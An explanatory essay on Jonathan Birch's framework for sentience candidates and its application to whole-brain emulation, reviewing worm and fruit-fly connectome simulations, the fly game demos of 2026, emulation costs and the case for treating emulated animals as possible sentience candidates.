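# Brain emulations, artificial evolution and neural organoids: possible sentience and the case for precaution

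## What sentience is, and when a being counts as a candidate for it

Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. Few people doubt that dogs and cats are sentient, but the question is much harder to answer for the products of three lines of research. In whole-brain emulation, researchers aim to reproduce the workings of an animal's entire brain in software, closely enough to recreate the animal's behaviour. In artificial evolution, agents in a simulated world vary and reproduce, and the more successful ones leave more descendants over many generations. Neural organoids are small three-dimensional tissues, grown from stem cells, that model part of the brain, often the human brain.

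People judge whether a dog is in pain from its kinship with humans, its similar body and behaviour they can interpret. For brain emulations, evolved agents and neural organoids, such evidence is missing or misleading. An emulated mouse brain would have no body unless someone simulated one. An evolved agent might nurse a simulated wound, but its ancestors would all be programs. A human organoid shares human genes, the closest kinship possible, but has no behaviour unless someone connects it to a machine.

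In *The Edge of Sentience*, Jonathan Birch (2024) uses one framework for the three cases and for unresponsive patients, fetuses, crabs and insects. Birch is a philosopher at the London School of Economics, and much of the field's vocabulary comes from his work. The UK government brought octopuses, crabs and lobsters under a new animal welfare law on the advice of a review he led.

### Sentience and its neighbours

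Birch's definition of sentience has two parts, experience and valence. A state is an experience if there is "something it is like" to be in it, a phrase that goes back to the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Smelling coffee is an experience in this sense, but making red blood cells in one's bone marrow is not. An experience has valence if it feels good or bad to whoever has it. Pain and pleasure are the standard examples, but boredom, breathlessness and comfort also qualify, and so might feelings for which humans have no word.

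Consciousness is broader than sentience, since a creature could in principle have experiences that are neither pleasant nor unpleasant. The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka have speculated that the earliest nervous systems produced something like the static on an untuned television, which would have made the animals that had them conscious but not sentient. Whether such a being would matter morally is disputed. The philosopher David Chalmers uses the thought experiment of a "philosophical Vulcan", who is conscious but has no emotions, to argue that consciousness itself is what matters morally. *The semantic indeterminacy of sentience*, a blog essay on the early chapters of Birch's book, notes that Birch grants the Vulcan moral significance on separate grounds, and objects that Birch therefore seems to agree with Chalmers.

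Sentience is also distinct from intelligence. Intelligence can make sentience easier to detect, because an octopus can do more than a snail and so has more ways to show what it feels. This does not mean that the snail feels less. In a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Birch said that sentience is enough for a being to matter morally, and that there is no "VIP tier" for more intelligent beings. This is relevant to emulation because a faithful copy of a mouse's brain need not be more intelligent than a mouse.

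Personhood, the standing of a full member of the moral or legal community, is also separate from sentience. Birch argues that the ethics of abortion depends mainly on personhood and bodily autonomy, and that the onset of fetal sentience does not settle it. By the same reasoning, calling a human organoid possibly sentient would not mean calling it a person.

Nociception is the detection of actual or potential tissue damage by specialised receptors. In humans it usually leads to pain, but the two are distinct. When someone touches a hot stove, a reflex that bypasses the brain starts pulling the hand away before the pain arrives. Pain also has two components, a sensory one that locates the injury and an affective one that makes it unpleasant. Birch separates them by imagining two painkillers. Doctors would have good reason to prescribe one that removed the unpleasantness, even if the patient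 could still point to the injury. A drug that removed only the patient's sense of where the injury was would be a poor painkiller, because the misery would be as intense as before.

Some scientists use the word "sentience" much more loosely. DishBrain was a network of roughly a million human or mouse cortical neurons that controlled the paddle in a game of Pong. In 2022 the team behind it announced that the cells exhibited sentience, by which they meant "responsiveness to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes". Birch objects that nearly any living cell would meet that definition, including those of a brain-dead person.

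### Candidates and investigation priorities

No one can currently establish that a crab is sentient, and Birch does not expect research to settle such questions soon. He therefore replaces "is it sentient?" with a question that present evidence can answer. A system is a sentience candidate if the evidence about it meets two conditions:

- it implies a realistic possibility of sentience, one that it would be irresponsible to ignore in policy decisions that affect the system;
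- it is rich enough for people to identify risks to the system's welfare, and to design and assess precautions against them.

A being can meet the first condition even if its sentience is well short of probable. But it isn't enough that nobody can rule its sentience out, because theory is so immature that nobody can rule out anything. Birch gave 80,000 Hours the example of someone who warns against using antibacterial soap on Tuesdays, because it causes the bacteria unbearable pain, but thinks Wednesdays are fine. No theory refutes this person with certainty, but they are unreasonable because they have no evidence that favours their advice over the alternatives.

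The second condition excludes systems about which scientists know so little that any precaution would be a guess. Birch classes some of these systems as investigation priorities. An investigation priority is not a sentience candidate, but further study could plausibly make it one, and human activity affects it in ways that might call for precautions if it were a candidate.

On Birch's principles, once a being counts as a candidate for sentience, it is reckless or negligent to create risks of suffering for it without considering which precautions would be proportionate to those risks. It may turn out that no precaution is proportionate.

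He classes an adult mouse and an adult insect as candidates. He classes the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, whose usual hermaphrodite form has 302 neurons, as an investigation priority. A sample of cortical tissue is not a candidate. His verdicts on the mouse and the tissue follow mostly from theories of the brain, while those on the insect and the worm also depend on close study of behaviour.

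### Cortex or midbrain

The neocortex is the six-layered outer part of the mammalian brain. The midbrain, at the top of the brainstem, evolved much earlier, and all vertebrates have one. Birch sets out five positions on which of these structures sentience requires, from the least inclusive to the most. He claims that scientists should be able to agree that all five are realistic, even if they don't agree on which is correct, and that policy should take account of each.

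| Position | What sentience requires | Could a mouse be sentient? | A fish? | An insect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Mechanisms found only in primates, for example in the granular prefrontal cortex | No | No | No |
| R2 | Mechanisms found only in the mammalian neocortex | Yes | No | No |
| R3 | The neocortex, or a structure that does a similar job, such as the pallium of a bird | Yes | Open | Open |
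| R4 | The midbrain of a vertebrate | Yes | Yes | No |
| R5 | The midbrain, or a structure that does a similar job, such as the central complex of an insect | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The mouse is an easy case because it could be sentient under four of the five positions. A scientist who holds R1 can still accept it as a candidate, since candidacy requires only that one of the other four positions might be right.

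Birch's map leaves out the view that sentience needs language, because people who lose their language after a brain injury and then recover can often describe what they experienced in between. It also leaves out the idea that more neurons mean more feeling. The human cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons and the cortex about 16 billion, yet people born without a cerebellum can have normal cognitive development apart from trouble controlling their movements. An organoid's cell count alone may therefore be a poor guide to whether it is sentient.

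The dispute over whether sentience depends on the cortex or the midbrain has lasted because each side can explain the other's evidence. Jaak Panksepp, a neuroscientist who studied emotion in rats, held that basic feelings such as fear and rage arise in the midbrain. He had three main reasons. Electrically stimulating regions below the cortex produces strong, coherent emotional behaviour, while stimulating the cortex hardly ever does. Slight damage to one midbrain region, the periaqueductal grey, drastically reduces an animal's motivation, and heavy damage leaves it unresponsive. Finally, rats still played more or less normally when experimenters had destroyed their neocortex soon after birth.

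Joseph LeDoux, who also spent his career studying rats, can accept all of this and still hold that feelings depend on the cortex. On his model, circuits below the cortex run defensive behaviour unconsciously, and a feeling arises only when the cortex re-represents their activity. Destroying the midbrain would then end consciousness much as unplugging a television blanks the screen, which wouldn't show that feelings arise in the midbrain.

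Studies of human patients have not settled the dispute over midbrain theories. People with blindsight, a result of damage to the primary visual cortex, report seeing nothing in part of their visual field but do far better than chance when asked to guess what is there. One patient, who reported seeing nothing anywhere in the visual field, walked the length of a corridor and avoided the obstacles. Most researchers infer that the midbrain pathway behind this ability is unconscious, which would count against midbrain theories. The philosopher Ian Phillips thinks the patients may see consciously, but so badly that they do not call it seeing. One of them described "a black shadow moving on a black background". Birch agrees with the majority but considers Phillips's interpretation reasonable.

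A sample of cortical tissue is a poor candidate for sentience on either theory. R4 and R5 exclude it because it has no midbrain. Cortex-centred theorists also think that the brainstem has to switch experience on, and the tissue has no brainstem. This fits Birch's proposal to treat an organoid as a candidate if it has a working brainstem, or an equivalent, that regulates arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles.

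### Computation or living tissue

A second dispute matters a great deal for anything that runs on a computer, but little for organoids. Computational functionalism is the view that carrying out the right computations is enough for consciousness, whatever system carries them out. Biological naturalism is the view that consciousness depends on properties of living systems that computation alone does not reproduce. If biological naturalism is true, even an exact emulation of a mouse brain feels nothing. An evolved agent can be sentient only if functionalism is true and the agent has also evolved something that performs the functions of a cortex or a midbrain.

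The biological view goes back at least to 1958, when the philosopher Herbert Feigl accepted that machines would play games and prove theorems but suggested that sentience needs complex organic processes. Anil Seth and Peter Godfrey-Smith, among others, hold related views today. Birch has come to doubt them, but he also thinks that the usual contrast between software and substrate is too simple. A brain is organised at many scales, from the connections between large regions down to events inside single neurons, and any change of material changes what happens at the small scales. Much of the dispute is therefore about which of these scales matter for sentience.

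Birch calls the view at one end large-scale computational functionalism. It holds that only a system's overall architecture matters for consciousness. A common example of such an architecture is the global workspace, a central hub that takes in information from many specialised systems and broadcasts it back to them. If having such a hub is enough for consciousness, fairly simple programs might be conscious. But if events inside neurons matter, a copy of a brain made from its wiring alone would leave out something essential.

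The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed testing this by replacing parts of a person's brain with implants that do the same work, then asking whether the person's experience has changed. Birch doubts that either answer would settle much. If experience faded, the implant might simply have matched the wrong functions. If the person reported no change, a sceptic could reply that the implant had preserved the reports but not the experience. Birch treats both sides as realistic, and told 80,000 Hours that he would not give any single theory of consciousness more than a 50% chance of being correct.

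Philosophers also disagree about whether a conscious subject needs a body and the ability to act. Susan Hurley argued that it does, because a subject must have a unified perspective and that unity depends on action. Birch finds the argument inconclusive, since fragmented forms of consciousness may be possible. He also doubts that a real body provides anything that a rich enough virtual one could not. If a body is necessary but a virtual one is enough, emulations and evolved agents could meet the requirement, while an isolated organoid could not.

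### How markers work

Because theories of sentience are so unsettled, the case for a particular animal or system usually depends on markers, which are observable features that raise the probability of sentience without proving it. Birch compares them to the symptoms of a disease, where no single symptom is conclusive but several together make the diagnosis more likely. A marker is useful if it raises the probability of sentience on at least one theory that deserves some credence and lowers it on none, so researchers who disagree about theory can still agree on a marker.

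The review for the UK government used eight such criteria, all about pain. One is flexible self-protection, such as tending a wound. An animal that rubs or guards the spot where it is hurt probably represents where the injury is, and a simple withdrawal reflex does not require that.

Another is the motivational trade-off. Hermit crabs weigh the strength of an electric shock against the quality of the shell they would have to abandon to escape it. Matilda Gibbons and colleagues gave bumblebees a choice of heated feeding pads and found that the bees accepted hotter pads for sweeter sugar solution, apparently weighing the two before they approached. Such behaviour suggests a central system that compares risks with rewards. Bjorn Merker, who also traces sentience to the midbrain, argues that such a system is enough for sentience.

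A third criterion is whether an injured animal learns to dose itself with a painkiller or comes to prefer a place where it received one. In 2021, Robyn Crook tested for such a preference in pygmy octopuses, with seven or eight animals in each group. Octopuses injected with acetic acid in a chamber they had liked came to avoid that chamber and to prefer one where they had received lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. They also scraped at the injection site until they received lidocaine, which also silenced the heightened activity in the nerves running from the arm to the brain. Birch points out that if the animals had merely linked the pattern on the chamber walls with acid, the sight of the walls should have set off the scraping, but instead their preference between places changed.

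The evidence from these markers is mixed for insects. Entomologists have seen a locust keep feeding while a mantis ate it, and insects put their full weight on a crushed foot. Birch takes this as a reason to doubt that insects respond to injury as mammals do, though they could still have other good and bad feelings. The evidence for sentience includes the bees' trade-offs and experiments in which stressed bees and fruit flies respond to an ambiguous signal as if it predicted something bad. It also includes the central complex, a brain structure that, according to Andrew Barron and Colin Klein, models the moving body in space much as the vertebrate midbrain does. Because every adult insect has a central complex, Birch generalizes from a few well-studied species to the roughly one million known ones. He classes larvae, whose central complex is not fully developed, as investigation priorities.

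This step is contestable, and Birch acknowledges that a different panel of experts might class most adult insects as investigation priorities too. The argument from the central complex also relies on large-scale computational functionalism, because insect and vertebrate brains differ so much in detail. Someone who accepts insects as sentience candidates on this ground has already accepted part of what the case for emulations depends on.

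A behavioural marker of sentience can become weaker evidence once its mechanism is known, as happened with the worm *C. elegans*. The worm will cross a drying surface to reach an attractive smell only if it is hungry enough, which looks like a trade-off. The philosopher Liz Irvine has argued that it meets many of the criteria for pain. But researchers have found that hunger dampens the neuron that detects the threat, most likely through a single inhibitory connection, so the behaviour can be explained without supposing that the worm represents a danger and a reward and compares them. Birch therefore discounts the behaviour as evidence. He still keeps the worm as an investigation priority because nobody can yet show that a nervous system is too small for sentience.

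Learning is very weak evidence that a dish of neurons feels. A rat's spinal cord can acquire a simple conditioned response after researchers have disconnected it from the brain, and even a single neuron from a sea slug will fire more often after a reward signal.

### The gaming problem

Engineers at Imperial College London have built a robotic patient for training doctors. When a trainee presses on it, its face shows an expression of pain, which helps the trainee learn how much force to use. Birch imagines a visitor who knows nothing about the project and is horrified to see what looks like people torturing a robot. Nobody intends to deceive the visitor, but the machine only registers pressure and maps it to an expression, and that isn't enough for pain on any credible theory. A pained face is good evidence of pain in a human, but it is worthless as evidence here because the designers put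 it there to match what people recognise as pain.

Birch calls this the gaming problem. Markers lose their value as evidence when a system, or its designer, reproduces them because people treat them as signs of sentience. He compares it to greenwashing, where oil companies meet the published criteria of funds meant to exclude them. A marker is evidence of sentience only if sentience is the best explanation for it, and gaming is another possible explanation. When one marker is doubtful in an animal, researchers can look for several more. This doesn't solve the gaming problem, because the process that reproduced the first marker can reproduce the others.

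How serious the problem is depends on where the behaviour came from. Large language models are the worst case, because their training text is full of information about how people describe feelings and which descriptions others believe. An octopus has no such information. Birch thinks the problem does not arise for neuron-by-neuron emulations of animal brains. That seems right as long as the copied brain produces the behaviour. If engineers adjusted a simulated mouse until it tended its wounds convincingly, the wound-tending would be weak evidence of sentience, because their adjustments would explain it.

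### Objections to the idea of candidacy

"Realistic possibility" has no agreed threshold, and Birch attaches no number to it. A critic could say that calling a being a "candidate" only restates in scientific-sounding terms what the speaker already believes. The UK review partly supports this criticism. It found strong evidence for octopuses and very little for one suborder of shrimps, but the law needed a single cutoff. The review recommended covering all decapods, the order that includes crabs, lobsters and shrimps, on the ground that a law framed in terms of suborders would confuse the officials who had to apply it.

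Birch accepts that the threshold involves a value judgement about when it becomes irresponsible to ignore the evidence, and argues that no scheme for acting under uncertainty can avoid one. Evidence still constrains the judgement, since none of the five positions allows for sentience in a brain-dead body or a single cell. He adds that the exact threshold matters less if investigation priorities also get some provisional protection, as he recommends for farmed insects. This last reply is the most persuasive, but it moves some of the disagreement to the boundary between investigation priorities and beings that don't qualify even as those, where there is less evidence. A new kind of organoid or evolved agent will start at that boundary, with no research record.

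The other objection is that "sentience" may not refer to a single thing. *The semantic indeterminacy of sentience* favours the view that "consciousness" and "sentience" refer loosely to several different processes. If so, some beings would be neither definitely sentient nor definitely non-sentient, and the ethics of how to treat them would be equally indeterminate. Birch says he would like this view to be false, but he replies that someone who holds it can still use the five-position map. They can read "sentience" as a label for the whole family of processes and decide later which ones matter morally. That may work for mice, in which attention, memory and the evaluation of good and bad occur together. But engineers could build a system that has a global workspace and evaluates nothing, and we would need to decide which processes matter morally before we could decide how to treat it.

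## Whole-brain emulation and how close today's simulations come

Researchers have complete wiring maps for a worm and a fruit fly, and programs based on these maps reproduce some of what the animals do. In September 2026, a new map of the fly prompted a series of videos in which a "fly brain" appeared to play computer games. None of these programs is a whole-brain emulation in the strict sense, although some of the fly models meet most of the conditions for one.

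Here, "emulation" has the strict sense given in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025). A simulation produces the same outputs as a brain from the same inputs, by any means. An emulation does so by reproducing the brain's internal causes, down to some chosen level of biological detail. The survey's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

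Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the survey's companion website, list five conditions for even a minimal emulation:

- it covers nearly all the neurons in the brain (at least 95% on the website, 90% in the survey itself);
- its connections follow an accurate map of individual synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another;
- it includes different types of cell;
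- its neurons are at least "point neurons", which add up their inputs as if the whole cell were a single point;
- it runs on the timescale of spikes, the brief electrical pulses that most neurons use to signal.

The list includes neither learning nor neuromodulation, in which chemicals such as dopamine change how whole circuits respond. A model could therefore qualify as a minimal emulation and still be a poor copy of the animal. Zanichelli and colleagues treat how faithful a model is as a separate question, which only measurement can answer.

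### From a dead brain to a running model

Whole-brain emulation starts with mapping the brain's wiring. Technicians preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice under an electron microscope. Software aligns the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result, a connectome, is in effect a table of which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses. This procedure destroys the brain, so recordings of neural activity have to come from the same animal beforehand or from other animals.

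Next, each connection needs a sign and a strength. Software predicts from the images which transmitter a neuron releases, and modellers use the prediction to class the neuron as excitatory or inhibitory. They often calculate the strength by multiplying the number of synapses by one constant for the entire brain. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, made this constant the only free parameter of their fly model. They set it so that sugar would activate the motor neuron that lifts the fly's mouthparts.

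Software can wrongly predict whether a neuron excites or inhibits others. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, simulated a fly network in which two large cells excited the centre for learning about smells. In a real fly these cells inhibit it, but the software had predicted the wrong transmitter for them.

The modeller then needs equations for the neurons themselves. One of the simplest choices is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which adds up its inputs, gradually leaks back towards its resting voltage, and fires if the voltage crosses a threshold. In the version that Shiu and colleagues used, and that Minnick and colleagues kept unchanged, two equations govern each neuron between spikes:

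τₘ · dv/dt = v₀ − v + g

τₛ · dg/dt = −g

Here *t* is time and *v* is the voltage across the neuron's membrane. The resting voltage *v₀* is −52 millivolts (mV). The input currently arriving from other neurons is *g*, also in millivolts. The constant τₘ, 20 milliseconds, sets how slowly the voltage responds, and τₛ, 5 milliseconds, sets how quickly the input fades. When *v* passes −45 mV the neuron fires, *v* returns to −52 mV and *g* to zero, and for 2.2 milliseconds the neuron does not respond to input. After a delay of 1.8 milliseconds, the spike changes *g* in each neuron downstream by

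Δg = s · n · 0.275 mV

where *s* is +1 for an excitatory neuron and −1 for an inhibitory one, and *n* is the number of synapses in the connection.

Suppose that a resting neuron receives 100 synapses from each of three others. A and B are excitatory, and C is inhibitory. If only A fires, *g* jumps to 27.5 mV and starts to fade. The voltage peaks about 9 milliseconds later at −47.7 mV, short of the −45 mV threshold. If A and B fire together, *g* jumps to 55 mV, the voltage crosses the threshold after about 4 milliseconds, and the neuron fires. If C fires at the same moment as A and B, it cancels the input from one of them and the neuron does not fire. A single excitatory neuron would need about 160 synapses onto the resting neuron to make it fire without other input.

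To get behaviour, researchers put the network into a simulated body in a simulated world. They need one rule to convert what the body meets into activity in sensory neurons, and another to convert the firing of motor neurons into movement. Finally, they compare the model with the animal. They can check it against neural recordings that they did not use to build it, or they can activate and silence the same neurons in both and compare the effects.

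### OpenWorm

With only 302 neurons, the worm *C. elegans* looked like an easy animal to simulate. John White and colleagues published its wiring diagram, with roughly 5,000 chemical synapses, in 1986 after 15 years of work. OpenWorm, an open-source project begun in 2011, set out to simulate the whole animal, from its ion channels to its behaviour. Its simulated worm can crawl, but in the version Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals pass from the neurons to the body and not back, so the worm cannot sense the results of its own movements. It does not yet follow a smell to food, seek out a preferred temperature or learn, all of which real worms do.

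One reason is that the diagram shows where the synapses are but not how strongly they act or what happens inside each neuron. Most of the worm's neurons are thought not to spike, and to signal instead through graded changes in voltage that depend on their ion channels. Scientists have direct electrical recordings for only a small subset of those channels, so OpenWorm's builders had to estimate many values from other species. Worms also learn to approach smells that they associate with food, but a diagram of the connections at one moment does not show how experience changes them.

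Some of the worm's signals do not follow its wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses. Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded, measuring 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the anatomy predicted. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 of these chemicals, called neuropeptides, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that accounts for them.

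A later project, BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, has done better. It models 136 of the neurons, with many compartments per cell and 14 types of ion channel, and its simulated worm senses its surroundings and zigzags towards an attractive chemical. To achieve this, the researchers adjusted properties of the synapses that they could not measure until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. They had electrical recordings to check only five of the neurons. The model also covers fewer than half of the neurons, so it fails the first condition for a minimal emulation.

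A worm simulation runs on ordinary consumer hardware, so computing power was not the main obstacle. In 2023 Haspel and colleagues proposed collecting the missing data by systematically stimulating every neuron and recording the effects. They expected this to take thousands of hours of experiments.

### The fly without a body

A fruit fly has more than 400 times as many neurons as the worm, yet simple models of it have worked surprisingly well. One likely reason is that neuroscientists already knew what many individual types of fly neuron do, so they could test the models against that knowledge. Fly brains also vary little from one animal to the next, and much of their function is wired in.

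Shiu and colleagues modelled 127,400 neurons of the adult fly brain with the equations above, using the same parameters for every cell. When they activated the neurons that detect sugar, the motor neuron that lifts the rostrum, the largest segment of the mouthparts, fired in every simulation. When they shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only 1 of 100 simulations. Also activating the neurons that detect bitterness suppressed the response, as bitter tastes do in real flies.

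They reported that the model predicted the effects of activating particular neurons with more than 90% accuracy. This figure comes from a test of 106 cell types in the brain's feeding region. They activated each type in the model, then used light to activate the same type in living flies and watched whether the rostrum lifted. The model predicted that 11 types would lift it, and 10 did. Of the 95 types it predicted would have no effect, 4 lifted it.

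That makes 101 correct answers out of 106, or 95%. But only 14 of the types lifted the rostrum at all, so always answering "no" would have scored 87%. The model found 10 of those 14 with only one false alarm, which is more informative than the overall score and still impressive for a model with one free parameter. The test did not measure how accurately the model would reproduce the behaviour of a whole fly.

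Neurons in the model are silent until something stimulates them, so an inhibitory neuron that acts alone has no activity to suppress. This may be why the model missed the effect of one inhibitory cell type that makes real flies extend their mouthparts. It also missed the effect of a cell type that appears to depend on neuropeptides, which the model leaves out.

### The fly in a simulated body

Shiu has since joined Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco. In March 2026 Eon publicised a fly whose simulated brain was connected to a simulated body. The demonstration is hard to assess. *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?*, a blog post apparently about Eon's fly, complained that the company had released no code and that nobody could really verify what it had done. The blogger then rebuilt part of it in about three days, using the company's description and an earlier public release of its connectome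 code. The figure of over 90% does not validate this fly either, because Shiu and colleagues obtained it from a simulated brain without a body.

The map behind the 2024 model covered the brain but not the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. This was a serious limitation for this kind of work, because the cord contains the motor neurons for the legs. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026), published on 3 September 2026, maps both the brain and the nerve cord of a male fly. The map has 166,691 neurons (*Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, 2025 preprint) and 125 million synaptic connections (Januszewski and Jain, *A connectomics milestone*, 2026). The reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour (MRC LMB, *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous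 system*). Researchers also have a map of a female's brain and nerve cord, so they can now trace a path from a sense organ to a leg in either sex.

Minnick and colleagues used the female map for the most careful test so far of what the wiring can do by itself. They built a network of 172,433 neurons, kept the 2024 parameters and trained nothing. They first tested it without a body, on 15 pathways whose role in the fly is known. Seven met criteria the researchers had written down in advance. Pathways generally worked if they supplied at least about 2% of their target's input synapses.

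Some of the other pathways failed for reasons the map could not show. In the simulation, the giant fibre, a neuron that triggers the fly's escape take-off, did not activate its motor neuron. In the animal, the two are also joined by electrical synapses, which the map does not record, and the pathway worked once the researchers added a connection by hand. Neurons that steer a walking fly appear to work by reducing activity on one side, which is impossible in a network with no activity to reduce. The 2024 model had a similar problem.

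The team then put the network into a simulated body and let 20 virtual flies search nine arenas for 32 odour sources behind walls. The flies differed only in their random inputs and starting conditions.

| Version of the fly | Share of odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| Wiring as mapped | 95% |
| Same numbers and signs of connections, but with shuffled partners | 18% |
| Mushroom body (the centre for learning about smells) removed | 11% |
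| Random walk at the fly's speed | 7% |

Sensory feedback was also essential. When the researchers replayed a fly's recorded leg commands from a starting position rotated by 30 degrees, the fly reached 2% of an arena's sources on average, compared with 94% for a fly that could sense where it was going.

The 95% is easy to over-read, however, because a hand-written rule steers the fly. The rule compares the odour on the left and right and calculates which way to turn. The wiring supplies this rule with a single number, the valence, which sets whether the fly approaches or avoids the odour and how strongly. In a separate arena with three sources, flies without a mushroom body found none. When the researchers fixed the valence at a constant value, the same flies found all three every time. The experiment therefore shows that the mapped wiring turns a smell into a sensible "approach" signal and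 that shuffled wiring mostly does not, but it doesn't show that the network can navigate to the food. The walking rhythm also comes from the body model, and the motor neurons only adjust how strongly each leg moves.

Learning worked only in part. The researchers used an external reinforcement signal to weaken certain synapses in the mushroom body while the fly smelled an odour. All 20 flies had reached the odour's source before training, and none did afterwards. But the flies came to avoid the odour just as much if the signal arrived without it. In a real fly, an odour activates 5 to 10% of the main cells of the mushroom body, the Kenyon cells. In the model, about two-thirds of them kept firing with no odour present, so the network could not link the punishment to the odour. The flies learned the association properly only after the researchers reduced one class of synapse to 15% of its mapped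 strength.

This model has the neurons, synapse-level map and spikes required for a minimal emulation. It is weakest on cell types, because all its neurons follow the same equations with the same parameter values and differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit other neurons.

### Doom, Minecraft and Beat Saber

The videos of September 2026 used the male map. Evan Sinclair Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, made the first to spread widely, connecting a model of the connectome to Minecraft two days after the map's release. Huxiu, a Chinese news site, reports in *全球首个雄性果蝇完整神经连接图发布，数字果蝇进入游戏世界* (2026) that events in the game become inputs to the network, and its simulated activity then influences which action the fly takes, such as flying, grooming or looking for food. People designed the rules that link the network to the game. In the Doom project, by an engineer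 at the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, each frame of the game stimulates sensory neurons, according to Slashdot's *Male Fruit Fly Brain Trained to Play Doom* (2026). Others had the fly play Super Mario 64 and the rhythm game Beat Saber.

Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the fly connectome projects whose source code he could find and concluded that most of them do not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber project's creator acknowledged that it was overtrained on one track and could not play others, so it makes little use of its visual input. Other projects train a flexible control program on top of the connectome, or adjust the connectome's connection strengths by backpropagation, the standard method for training artificial neural networks. Mineault considers the connectome "beside the point" in these projects.

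In an experiment that Minnick and colleagues cite, researchers connected a worm's wiring to a simulated fly's body through a decoder trained to imitate real flies. The body walked like a fly, which shows how much a trained decoder can do. Such a demonstration provides little evidence about the wiring unless shuffling the connections worsens the performance. Shiu's and Minnick's teams both ran this control.

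In the game projects, the fly's wiring carries activity from neurons people chose to stimulate to neurons people chose to read. People or training also supply the translation between neural activity and the game, and often the skill itself. Mineault still welcomes the projects as public engagement with science, and thinks some of the more realistic experiments may produce real results.

### Larger brains

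The survey by Zanichelli and colleagues supplies most of the figures below, which I have brought up to date for the fly.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Best coverage of live activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | About 300 | Complete | About half of the neurons |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, corrections under way | About 80% of the brain |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete for both sexes, with nerve cord | Tens of thousands of neurons |
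| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex, 0.2% of the brain | About a million neurons, all in the cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of cortex | Very small regions, in patients |

Even the better recordings are mostly too slow to catch individual spikes, and last for minutes or hours.

The zebrafish larva is probably the next candidate for a serious attempt at emulation. It is a vertebrate, so it has a midbrain, and its body is transparent, so researchers can watch most of its brain at work. Existing models each cover part of the problem. Vishwanathan and colleagues mapped about 3,000 neurons in the brainstem and correctly predicted how strongly different groups of them respond to eye position. Immer and colleagues trained a neural network on recordings of about 70,000 neurons to predict the brain's activity moments ahead. Their model covers far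 more of the brain but doesn't include its wiring or a body, and by the survey's definitions it is a simulation rather than an emulation.

Newer data could bring these approaches together. In September 2026 Januszewski and Jain announced a preliminary dataset that combines neural activity and structure from the same larval fish. They also described a forthcoming whole-brain dataset that includes the cells' molecular types, information the worm and fly models largely lack. A fully corrected wiring map of the zebrafish brain was still to come, and their plans for the mouse covered only part of the brain.

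*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the survey, estimates that emulating an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly, bee or small fish, would cost at most a few hundred million dollars and could happen within the decade. It puts a mouse at $1 billion or more and a human at $10 billion or more, though a chart in the same document uses a budget of $100 billion for the human connectome alone. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* suggests that human brain emulation is likely a few decades away.

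These estimates depend heavily on the cost of mapping. It has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the original worm to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects, mainly because microscopes are faster and AI now does much of the tracing. At $100 per neuron, a mouse connectome would still cost $7 billion. The summary projects that the cost per neuron will fall towards $1 by 2030, which would bring a mouse connectome down to about $70 million.

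Computing is a smaller obstacle, but not a trivial one. A simulated mouse brain would need 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, several times what a single top-end graphics chip held in 2025. A human brain would need 1 to 3 petabytes, about a thousand times as much. Estimates of the required processing speed are very rough. For a mouse, the survey gives about 0.1 quadrillion operations per second, while its companion website gives 5 to 10 quadrillion.

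Recording live brain activity may be the hardest part to scale up. Scientists can take as long as they need to image a dead brain, but physical limits may prevent them from ever recording every neuron in a living mouse at once. If so, researchers emulating a mouse brain would have to infer how most of its neurons behave from their structure and molecules. Nobody has yet shown that this works, even in a worm, so Zanichelli and colleagues want the field to solve the problem in small animals first.

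## Whether an emulated animal would be a sentience candidate

Suppose that a complete emulation of an insect, fish or mouse behaved in the ways that led people to treat the living animal as a sentience candidate. Birch argues that they would then have to treat the emulation as a candidate too, whether it moved through a virtual world or controlled a robot. His argument has four premises:

1. The living animal is a sentience candidate.
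2. The emulation shows the behavioural markers that made the animal a candidate.
3. Nobody has gamed those markers, so they are as good evidence in the emulation as in the animal.
4. The difference in material does not rule sentience out.

The conclusion is only that the emulation is a sentience candidate, which is much weaker than saying that it feels anything. Similarly, in the fourth premise Birch claims only that computational functionalism is a realistic possibility. He accepts that sentience might depend on events too small to affect behaviour, but thinks it would be wrong to gamble on that.

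The first premise limits which animals the argument covers. A perfect emulation of *C. elegans* would be an investigation priority at most, because the worm itself is no more than that. The mouse is an easy case, and the fruit fly is harder. In *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects’ welfare?* (2023), Crump, Gibbons and colleagues drew on a review of more than 300 studies to conclude that adult flies meet six of the eight criteria for pain. They knew of no adult insect that had convincingly failed a test for any of the criteria, though nobody has run the tests on most insects.

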